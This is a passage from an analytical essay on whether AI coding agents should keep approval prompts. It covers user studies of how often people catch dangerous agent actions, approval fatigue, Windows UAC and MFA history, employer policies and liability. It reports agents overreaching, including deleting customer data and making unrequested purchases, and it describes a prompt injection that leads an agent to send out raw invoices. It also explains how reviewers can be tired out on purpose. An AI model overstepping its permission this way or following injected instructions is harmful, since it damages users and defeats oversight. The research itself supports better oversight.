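That level is also a low standard, because it ignores customers. If one also counts what customers gain from the products, firms this similar invest more than the best level only when there are more than seven of them. Even this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. The supplier of the model may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and so collects only part of the value that its training creates for the firms.

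Competition makes products safer in Tsoy's model but less safe in the payoff table, because Tsoy's model assumes that safety costs money without making the product worse to use. That is roughly true of better training, a sandbox that rarely gets in the way, or a reviewer that works in under a second, but not of a prompt that asks the user for approval. Competition could therefore push vendors to spend more on safeguards that users don't notice and drop the ones they do, which is broadly what vendors did in 2026. Anthropic also commissioned a test of its reviewer against OpenAI's and published the result, which suggests that at least some customers care about safety.

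Tsoy also assumes that the firms pay for their accidents. A travel agency whose chatbot misleads customers loses those customers. But if a developer's agent deletes a client's database, the agent's vendor may lose one subscription, while the developer's employer and the client lose far more. In the formula, b is smaller when a firm bears a smaller share of the damage. With β = 1, a vendor that bears a quarter of the cost of accidents aims for half as much safety as one that bears all of it, and a vendor that bears a hundredth aims for a tenth.

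The model covers frequent, minor errors whose rate falls smoothly as training increases, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Prompts help most with rare, irreversible losses, but a vendor's own experience is least useful there, because it can drop the prompt and see no serious accident for a year. For prompts that guard against such losses, the payoff table is probably the better guide, and the vendor's incentive to keep them depends on how much of the eventual damage the law or the customer can make it pay for.

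## Do people catch dangerous actions when they are made to check?

Pushing vendors to keep approval prompts makes sense only if the people who answer them stop some of the damage. The earlier calculations of how much a prompt has to save used two catch rates, 13.6% from an experiment by Anthropic and 60% as an optimistic guess. A second experiment, on people supervising an everyday assistant, found a catch rate of almost exactly 60%. Approval prompts do very little if most users resemble Anthropic's testers, but well-designed prompts could stop most overreach if users can be more like the people in the second study.

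### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

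Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, and that person would have had to answer every prompt in the session.

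These testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were little help where the model failed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of 6. The commands that the model missed were apparently hard for people to catch too. But 6 is a small number, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so a few that both missed could account for much of the overlap.

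With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points in either direction. The setting is a much larger source of uncertainty. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could hurt anyone. A developer working on a client's database would presumably be more careful. On the other hand, people who know they are being watched tend to be more careful than usual.

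It is also unclear how many testers could recognise the danger. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced. Anthropic also does not report how often they refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well without noticing any danger.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also doesn't explain why testers who had seen only a few prompts missed about 83% of dangerous commands.

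### Eighteen actions in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, including posting publicly that the user was travelling, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

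One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the user. A third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
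|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model screens, user decides the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who approved or denied every action clearly read the prompts, since they denied 59.6% of the overreaching actions but only about 6% of the necessary ones, and spent about 8 seconds on each decision. Many of their misses came from letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. The task had not asked for the call, but many travellers would surely welcome it. Excluding that action, they denied 68% of the overreaching actions. About a third let the assistant read private messages, which is less strict about privacy than one might expect.

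In the second group, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the user, so a person approved each one that went ahead. If the model had blocked everything it passed to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 necessary actions.

People in this group, for whom software had removed some of the harmless requests, spent longer on each prompt (12 seconds instead of 8) but caught no more dangerous actions. This is discouraging for designs that rely on rare prompts to improve people's decisions, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case the screening had no fatigue to relieve.

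The people who wrote rules blocked the least, mainly because they put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. They approved 67% of it, compared with 40% in the first group. They even approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions that participants had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

It is unclear why writing rules went with more approvals. People who chose "never" for private information did not see prompts about it, so those who did see them were probably more permissive to begin with. But this can't fully explain the result, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Some people joined this group late, without random assignment, though the result was similar without them. The difference from the first group is statistically reliable, but the difference from the second is not once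 Yan corrects for the number of comparisons.

### Why one group caught four times as much

Yan's first group answered 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the difference in catch rates, because even the testers who saw the dangerous command early caught it just 17% of the time.

The share of bad requests may matter more. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants who had denied one had good reason to look out for the next. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. That is closer to real work, although most developers surely see clearly dangerous commands far less often than once a session.

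The two sets of prompts also required different knowledge to judge. Yan's described each action in ordinary words, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and kept technical names behind an icon. Participants could recognise a $25 lounge pass as overreach just by remembering that nobody had asked for one, whereas testers had to know what a command did to recognise that it was dangerous. Yan's participants also only had to supervise, while someone in the middle of a coding task has to deal with a prompt before they can continue.

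The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that technical expertise gave the testers much of an advantage. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

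These are self-reports, and people who know more about the risks may be more willing to admit carelessness. But developers who inspected diffs, which list what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without careful checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Anthropic's and Yan's studies differ in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell how much each difference matters by comparing them. Finding out requires an experiment that changes only what the prompt shows.

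### Showing what an action will do

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer answered 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six that broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants the agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

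The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of what the agent would run. The third also included the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done so far. The fourth organised the same facts as the third around a statement of the consequence. In the auditor example, the stated consequence was that the auditor would receive an attachment drawn from raw invoice rows.

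| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence, with the same facts | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People caught 76% of violations with the best prompt and 45% with the plainest. All four groups answered the same number of requests and faced the same share of violations, so better information alone can raise the catch rate a great deal. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Whether organising those facts around the consequence helped further is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it cut approved violations by 7.9 percentage points, but with only 20 people per prompt, the true effect could be anywhere from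 a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps, whether or not the facts were organised around the consequence.

Half of the requests in this experiment were violations, so the better prompts may be less useful in practice than they appear here. Suppose only one request in 100 breaks a restriction, and people behave as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 requests, users of the plain prompt would stop four or five of the ten violations and refuse about 83 harmless requests. Users of the consequence prompt would stop seven or eight violations and refuse about 140 harmless requests. They would stop three more violations but mistakenly refuse nearly 60 more requests.

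Real users would probably not keep refusing so often, since Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all permission prompts. But if people become less suspicious when violations are rare, they will probably also catch fewer of them. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main risk then, and recommend that future studies vary the share of violations.

A consequence prompt also depends on software that can work out the consequence. Every statement in the experiment was correct, but when the researchers tested their monitoring software separately, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. In a real product, a user would see no warning about most of the other 13, and might approve them more readily because the prompt looked thorough.

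Software that has enough information to write a good prompt can often decide without asking the user. Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions by itself, both when it found a violation and when it lacked the evidence to decide. With one agent, this cut the number of test runs that let a violation through from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. They suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks the evidence to decide and telling them what evidence is missing. This would give users a much smaller role than approving every action, but in these cases they may have information that the software lacks.

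### Making people think before they approve

Some designs try to change how people use information rather than the information itself. The simplest is a confirmation step, which can help when people are confirming their own decision. In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026) had people play Connect Four on a blockchain where nobody could take back a move. In one mode, players had to confirm each move in a separate window, and in the other, moves went through immediately. Among 39 players who used both modes in a balanced order, the win rate was 21.2% with confirmation and 9.5% without.

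Players used the window to cancel and replace 66 moves. The new move was better in 30 cases and worse in 15. Yet players preferred the mode without confirmation and thought they had played better in it. If users of agents make the same mistake, their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a prompt protects them.

The difference in wins only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis covers only each player's first four games. The bigger problem for our purposes is that the players knew what each move was for because they had just chosen it, whereas a developer who confirms an agent's command first has to work out what the command is for.

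Cognitive forcing functions require people to do some reasoning as well as click. In a well-known early experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

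When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing function. They chose the right ingredient for 8% of these meals without a forcing function and 27% with one. People who had no AI advice got 49% right, so the forcing functions restored only about half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the meals, forcing functions made no significant difference to accuracy, presumably because people who questioned bad advice more often sometimes questioned good advice too.

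This experiment broadly supports the claim it is often cited for, that users dislike the designs that work best, but the dislike was mild. The more people liked and trusted the version they used, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. On average, though, they rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 with a forcing function and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance and that a vendor could probably accept.

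Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on plans by asking 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group picked a step and identified what the AI had assumed there. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

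The effects were small. Ghosh and colleagues measure them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). People who considered assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who considered what might fail, and this was the largest effect in the study (V = 0.19). For two groups of similar size, that means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But people who considered assumptions did not accept flawed work significantly less often than people who just clicked "Proceed", which is the comparison a designer would care about most. They were more likely than the "Proceed" group to revise their view of whether the work was ready (V = 0.12), though a revised view can still be wrong.

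A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and between tasks, gives the opposite result. The people who considered assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that the "Proceed" group had (an odds ratio of 0.45). This may be a mistake in how the researchers coded the results. People also did better on the flawed tasks in this analysis but worse in the raw figures, and counting inaccurate answers as accurate would explain both reversals. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence that questions about a plan help people catch errors. It does suggest that adding more questions is a bad way to improve on one. People who answered both sets rated them as more helpful than the question about assumptions alone, but they also found them more demanding and did no better.

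In Anthropic's usage data, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual prompts, but this doesn't establish that people pay more attention to plans. A task usually has one plan and many prompts. If a task involves 16 prompts and users refuse each with an independent probability of 3%, they will refuse at least one in 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of tasks. With more than 16 prompts, they would refuse at least one prompt more often than they reject the plan.

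Plans have the advantage that a user who rejects one stops the whole task before the agent has changed anything. But even a careful reader can't find a problem in a plan if it arises only after the agent starts work. In the auditor example, the user could have studied the plan and found nothing wrong, because the agent had not yet encountered the hidden instructions.

People can also try hard to check and still look in the wrong place. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents' work. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though the share of defects they caught varied widely. A forced step is therefore more likely to work if it leads people to the evidence that matters. Before deleting old branches, for example, an agent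 could ask the user which ones contain work that exists nowhere else, rather than ask for the repository's name, which the user can type without checking the branches.

### When asking less often is safer

If each prompt makes people a little worse at answering the next, a product could become safer by asking about fewer actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simulation around this idea. The probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests the reviewer has already handled:

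r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. Each further request lowers the probability of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who has handled 45 requests is 20 over capacity and catches a dangerous action with probability 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%.

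Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult, 83 of which were dangerous or needed approval. A model scored each action for risk. Actions that scored below a threshold ran without review, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
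|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about every action is less safe than asking about only some. This depends on whether the scoring model can identify harmless actions. If it removed requests at random, asking about every action would be safest, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that nobody reviews always goes through.

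An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Suppose the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests. If the product asks about 88% of routine actions, the reviewer sees 44 requests before the malicious one, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If it asks about 26%, the reviewer sees only 13 first and is still fresh enough to catch the malicious one.

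Turan tested no people and acknowledges that these results follow from assumptions about fatigue. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check. Its testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, a loss of about 70%. In Turan's equation, a reviewer with a capacity of 15 loses the same proportion after 50 requests. The assumed rate of decline is therefore at least plausible, but the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is not, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early on.

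The developer in the earlier example answers three prompts a day. If prompts that rare only bring the catch rate back to 17%, they are worth their cost once agents would otherwise cost the developer about $865 a year, up from $244 at a 60% catch rate. That is still far below the $21,600 needed to justify 60 prompts a day. But the developer would approve five out of six dangerous actions, which would leave a client's database poorly protected.

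To do much better, a product would probably also have to make its few prompts more informative. None of these experiments combined few prompts with a plain statement of the consequences while keeping dangerous actions as rare as they are in ordinary work. A vendor could test this by occasionally showing a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did, to consenting users working on their own projects.

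## Can defaults and employers' policies keep friction in place?

Even a prompt that people read carefully can't protect them once they turn it off. A vendor can make this less likely by turning the prompt on by default, and an employer can prevent users from changing the setting.

Defaults often last because changing them takes effort, even if it only means finding the right menu. People also tend to treat a default as advice, assuming that the vendor knows what suits most customers. Both reasons weaken when the default annoys people every day. In Claude Code's Manual mode, where the agent asks before most edits and commands, a developer can change modes by pressing Shift+Tab, which takes less time than answering a single 8-second prompt. Vendors' advice can also make strict settings seem temporary. In its *Codex Manual*, OpenAI advises newcomers to coding agents to start with the default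 permissions and loosen them for trusted projects "once the need is clear".

Inertia then keeps the looser setting in place. In CoCo, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, the approval mode applies to every project on the machine until the user changes it. Someone who turns approvals off on Monday to make one harmless edit in 500 files may still have them off on Friday when working on live data. Snowflake's *Permission modes* advises people to turn approvals back on as soon as such a task is done, but they have to remember to.

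### How Windows kept its prompts by weakening them

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in 2007, was a large test of a strict default. Most home computers had a single account with full administrative rights, so any program could change the system unnoticed. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) dimmed the screen and asked for approval before each system-level change. While the screen was dim, other programs could not click the approval button. Users could turn UAC off, but Microsoft admitted that the setting was hard to find.

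In *User Account Control*, Microsoft's Ben Fathi reports that people saw a prompt in half of their sessions in Vista's first months, and later in a third (a session was everything between logon and logoff or within 24 hours). Over roughly the same period, the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. Fathi mainly credits software companies, which rewrote programs that had unnecessarily required administrative rights. Some of the fall in prompts probably came from people installing less software as their computers aged. Still, whether or not anyone read the prompts, they seem to have improved security by annoying customers until developers fixed their products.

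The prompts did less to help the people answering them. Home users with administrative rights approved 89% of prompts, and later 91%. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts, 83% could explain why, though someone who knows why a prompt appeared may still not recognise a dangerous program.

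Windows 7 kept UAC but weakened the default. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four settings, the strictest of which matched Vista's. The new default prompted users when a program tried to change the system, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves. Computerworld reported that a Microsoft executive promised customers "a lot fewer UAC prompts".

Jon DeVaan wrote in *Update on UAC* that Microsoft gave half of a test group the old setting and the other half the new one. People found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 15% of sessions with the old setting had more than two prompts, compared with 4% with the new one. By that standard, the three prompts a day in the earlier cost example would be too many, although better-written prompts might be easier to tolerate.

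The two groups had similar rates of malware infection. This is only weak evidence that the extra prompts were useless, because DeVaan doesn't give the size of the groups or the number of infections, and a short test can easily miss a difference in something rare. Both groups also still saw a prompt before a program installed itself, which is when DeVaan thought UAC helped most.

Critics soon noticed that the UAC setting was itself a Windows setting, so a malicious program could turn UAC off without triggering a prompt. DeVaan replied that such a program would already have to be running on the computer. Many people commenting on his post were happy with the new default but wanted one more prompt, before any change to UAC itself. Although they welcomed fewer prompts, they evidently still valued a rare one that protected the rest. Microsoft soon agreed to add the prompt, according to Prince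 (2009).

Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a stricter Windows 11 feature that makes users verify their identity, for example with a fingerprint or PIN, before every administrative action. Windows grants administrative rights only to the program that needs them and removes them when that program closes. Microsoft first listed the feature in an October 2025 update, then withdrew it. According to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), the feature has begun to roll out again. It is off by default, though organisations can turn it on through their management tools. Microsoft has also advised leaving it off on computers that need the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers use, so some of the people most likely to run coding agents will go without it.

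Windows' User Account Control (UAC) has survived for nearly twenty years, but only after Microsoft cut the number of prompts, and Microsoft has not imposed the stricter version on everyone. Few companies have had customers as captive as Windows users, who would have had to replace much of their software to leave. Even so, one seller of Microsoft products said a customer wanted to switch to Apple because of UAC. Developers can replace a coding agent far more easily, so an agent vendor probably has less room to annoy users than Microsoft had.

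### Why required logins lasted

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) makes people prove their identity with something besides a password, such as a code from their phone. It also slows users down, but several vendors now require it after first making it optional, and there is little sign that customers left.

GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) in March 2023, starting with people whose accounts could do the most damage to software that others rely on. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled. At most about 5% left to avoid it, and probably fewer, because some of those who didn't enrol had likely just stopped using their accounts. Adoption among all active contributors rose by 54%. Requests for help with 2FA fell by a third, although GitHub had expected an increase.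 It attributes the fall to a better enrolment process.

While Microsoft left multi-factor authentication optional, only about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered it, by what the company called its most optimistic measure. Microsoft later turned on a package of protections called security defaults for 20 million customers with free accounts, and it reports that 94% have kept them. The first percentage counts users and the second counts customer organisations. Some free accounts may also be idle, with nobody to turn the protections off. But a gap this wide suggests that most organisations that had not bothered with the protection did not object to it either.

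The protection also appears to work. Microsoft's *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) states that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked MFA. Most accounts lacked it anyway, but if 9% had MFA and it made no difference, about 9% of hacked accounts should have had it too, and less than 0.1% did. Those figures imply that an account with MFA faced about a hundredth of the risk of one without it, or about a thirtieth if only 3% of accounts had MFA. The figures may come from different years, and careful organisations probably adopted MFA first, so the true effect could well be smaller.

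Snowflake did not let customers require MFA for all their staff until after a 2024 breach, in which attackers struck more than 100 customers' environments, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *With hundreds of Snowflake credentials published on the dark web* pointed out that users had to enrol themselves. Two months after the breach, Snowflake let administrators require MFA, according to ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA*.

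Snowflake then decided to require MFA itself and first promised to block password-only logins by November 2025, but it had trouble keeping to that deadline. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives a later schedule, in which the last stage moved from August to October 2026 after customers complained about its complexity. In February 2026, Snowflake released a tool that also lets customers extend their deadlines, according to its *Feb 12, 2026* (2026). That announcement reports a "significant increase" in adoption but gives no number, and Snowflake had earlier declined to answer Cybersecurity Dive's questions about adoption.

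Customers probably stayed partly because MFA takes so little of their time. If it takes 15 seconds each working day, that adds up to 55 minutes a year, compared with 29 hours for 60 agent prompts a day. Moving to a rival would not have helped much, since other software platforms were introducing similar rules; GitHub names RubyGems, PyPI and Amazon's cloud service, AWS. After a breach like Snowflake's, many customers also wanted the protection. According to Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub*, password-only login no longer met the standard that many of them demanded.

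These advantages are not guaranteed. Even DeVaan, who was in charge of defending security prompts at the time, mentioned in passing that he was switching banks because his bank had made its login so convoluted. One customer is not much evidence, however.

MFA also works when people complete it by habit, because a thief who has only the password still can't supply the code. An agent prompt protects users only if they think before answering it.

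| Friction | How often people meet it | How they can avoid it | Does it protect someone who complies by habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista's UAC prompts | In half of sessions at first | Through a setting that was hard to find | No |
| Required MFA | At login | By leaving the service | Yes, against stolen passwords |
| Claude Code's Manual mode | Before most edits and commands | By pressing Shift+Tab | No |

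The success of required multi-factor authentication is good evidence that vendors can keep rare friction in place, but not that requiring an agent's prompts in the same way would do any good. A vendor could make prompts before irreversible actions nearly as rare as logins, but would still have to get people to read them.

### What an employer can enforce

Snowflake's customers are mostly organisations, and the people in them who ask for stronger logins are often not the ones who have to type the codes. Employers could similarly require agents to ask for confirmation, leaving employees to answer the prompts. If a developer loses a company's database, the company pays for the damage, while the developer may only have a difficult week, so the company has more reason to want the prompts.

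In the earlier freelancer example, three prompts a day cost $147 a year and prevented $1,200 of damage, most of it to the client. An employer would bear the whole loss, so the prompts would be worthwhile even if developers caught only 13.6% of disasters, saving the employer $272. Sixty prompts a day would still cost more than all the damage they could prevent. An employer that cares only about money should therefore require a few prompts and remove the rest.

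The case for even a few prompts is fragile, because the employer also gains from speed. At $100 an hour, a developer's working year is worth $176,000. The three prompts bring a net gain of $1,053 at best, about 0.6% of that. If they reduced output by more than 0.6% in some other way, the company would do better without them. This could easily happen where agents work unattended. An engineer at the autonomous driving company Nuro told Anthropic that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. A prompt at 10:05 would have stopped the agent for the night. Snowflake recommends keeping approvals on for overnight jobs and accepting that the jobs may stall, but many managers would surely prefer to have the work done by morning.

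An employer that wants friction can enforce it through managed settings, which an administrator sets and employees cannot override. In CoCo, administrators can block bypass mode on every company machine. Employees then see the option greyed out, and anyone already using it goes back to the default approvals. By early 2026, companies could also forbid bypass mode in Claude Code, restrict which approval and sandbox settings employees could choose in Codex, and turn off blanket approval for GitHub Copilot's agent in the editor VS Code.

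Setting only the starting mode for a session is a much weaker measure. If a company makes Manual mode the default in Claude Code, employees can still switch out of it during a session with Shift+Tab unless the company also blocks the other modes.

Rules about particular actions are more durable, because Claude Code's deny and ask rules hold even in bypass mode. A company could let its developers use bypass mode and still make them confirm any command that deletes a branch from the shared server. Anthropic also lets organisations set individual connector tools, which link Claude to outside services, to always ask for approval. No mode overrides this setting, but it applies only in sessions that receive it.

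### What employers have done so far

Anthropic's accounts of three companies that use auto mode suggest that employers mainly want to get rid of frequent prompts. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, remembers managing permissions as a tedious cycle of listing approved commands and seeing the agent's commands rejected anyway. He and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session. At Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, an engineer who helps run the company's AI tools adopted auto mode because constant prompts were slowing his team down.

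Anthropic does not say that any of the three companies requires its employees to stay in auto mode. Much of the remaining friction depends on what individual employees choose. Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he dislikes having Claude speak for him. A cloud engineer at Gusto switches to checking each command himself when he works on live infrastructure. Nuro's engineers use their settings to block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

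These are sensible places to keep friction, but the people who chose them are experienced and were talking to the vendor, so they are probably more careful than most of their colleagues. A company that relied on such habits would be protected only when its careful engineers were at work. It could turn the same choices into managed rules and lose little speed, because nobody in these accounts seems to want an agent to email clients unsupervised.

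The companies do have safeguards that are harder for an individual to remove. Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside tools through a gateway that inspects them and limits what they can do. Garner records what its agents do and gives employees standard workflows, and Magnussen considers it "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own without such records. Neither measure interrupts anyone, and employers, like vendors, seem more willing to adopt safeguards that people do not notice.

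Nuro's experience also shows that a strict policy can push people to look for a way around it. Its engineers hated approving every action, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip approval altogether. One engineer began building his own reviewer, which approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person through the chat program Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. His solution was responsible, but an employee with less skill or patience could run an agent from a personal account, where the company's managed settings may not apply.

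An employee who uses an unapproved agent may have no sandbox or reviewer either. A policy can do net harm if it drives enough people to unapproved agents, just as frequent prompts can if they drive enough users to bypass mode. The employer's best defence is to give staff an approved agent they like using and to put the strictest checks on the systems that agents change.

Snowflake's login rule shows why it matters where a check is placed. Its first stage covered only people logging in through Snowflake's own web interface. They could still reach the same data from other software with just a password, until later stages closed that route. Managed settings in one agent leave the same gap because they don't apply to other agents. But Snowflake's own access permissions apply to every query, whichever program sends it. GitHub's proof of presence, which makes people authenticate again before high-impact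 actions, also depends on the server rather than the agent. A company that requires confirmation on the server can protect its shared branches even from agents it doesn't know about.

### People without an administrator

Most of these controls depend on one person setting the rules and another having to follow them. At home, one person usually does both. Fathi found that 75% of the computers Microsoft studied in 2008 had a single account with full administrative rights, so whoever found a prompt annoying could also remove it. In a small firm, the founder may run the agent and choose its settings with nobody to object. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, where his agent deleted three months of customer data.

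The vendor's default matters a great deal for these users. Microsoft's 94% suggests that small organisations will keep a protective default if it rarely bothers them. UAC's history suggests that a vendor will weaken a default that often interrupts users. A vendor can also make a few prompts compulsory. CoCo always asks before the agent runs code in a live web page or reads the clipboard, which may contain a password, and neither the user nor an administrator can change this. Such prompts can survive because most people seldom see them, but another vendor could still leave them out.

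Services that many people depend on can protect some users who have no administrator. GitHub chose whom to enrol first according to how much harm their accounts could do to others, so its rule covered lone developers as well as employees of large firms. For the same reason, it could require confirmation before anyone deletes widely used code. But this would not help a shop whose freelance developer runs an agent directly on the shop's server. The freelancer has no administrator, the server may have no such check, and the shop's owner may not know that the freelancer is using an agent.

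## Can liability and insurance make friction worth supplying?

In the payoff table for two competing vendors, each kept its prompt once the penalty for dropping it exceeded 4. Liability law could impose that penalty by making vendors pay for damage a prompt would have prevented.

The share of users' losses that a vendor must expect to pay before prompts are worth keeping depends on the prompts' catch rate. Suppose that keeping three prompts a day reduces a vendor's profit by $100 a year per developer. In the earlier example, an agent caused each developer an average loss of $2,000 a year, and three prompts with a 60% catch rate prevented $1,200 of it. Keeping the prompts is more profitable if the vendor would otherwise expect to pay more than a twelfth of that $1,200. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the prompts prevent only $272, and the threshold rises to about 37%.

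Under liability, the vendor also chooses the safeguard, and it may prefer to reduce what it pays for accidents with backups, a sandbox or automated review. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person to auto mode raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, which would be worth $12 a year here. A vendor that pays for accidents will therefore make users stop and check only where they catch problems that cheaper safeguards miss.

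### When an owner removes the guard

American courts have long dealt with employers who disable machine guards to speed up work. A leading case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Gerald Robinson, 17, had worked at a plastics company for about three weeks when a moulding machine crushed his hand. The machine had a safety gate and would not run while the gate was open. But his employer wanted to mould beads onto a continuous cord, so it had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window, and Robinson's hand went through it.

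A jury put 40% of the liability on the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice. The court reversed the verdict against Reed-Prentice because the machine had been safe when it was sold. It held that a manufacturer need not design a product that is "impossible to abuse", and that it made no difference whether Reed-Prentice could foresee the abuse. Reed-Prentice had seen identical machines with holes in their gates at the same factory. A dissenting judge pointed out that either of two changes, one costing $200 and the other at most $500, would have made the $28,000 machine safe for moulding beads.

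This reasoning would probably protect a vendor whose users alter its software. The user who published a patch to remove confirmations from Google's Antigravity did much the same as the employer who cut the hole. The makers of the safety equipment in *Frey v. Rockford Safety Equipment Co* were not liable either. The employer in that case had installed a switch, without their knowledge, that let a press run without its barrier.

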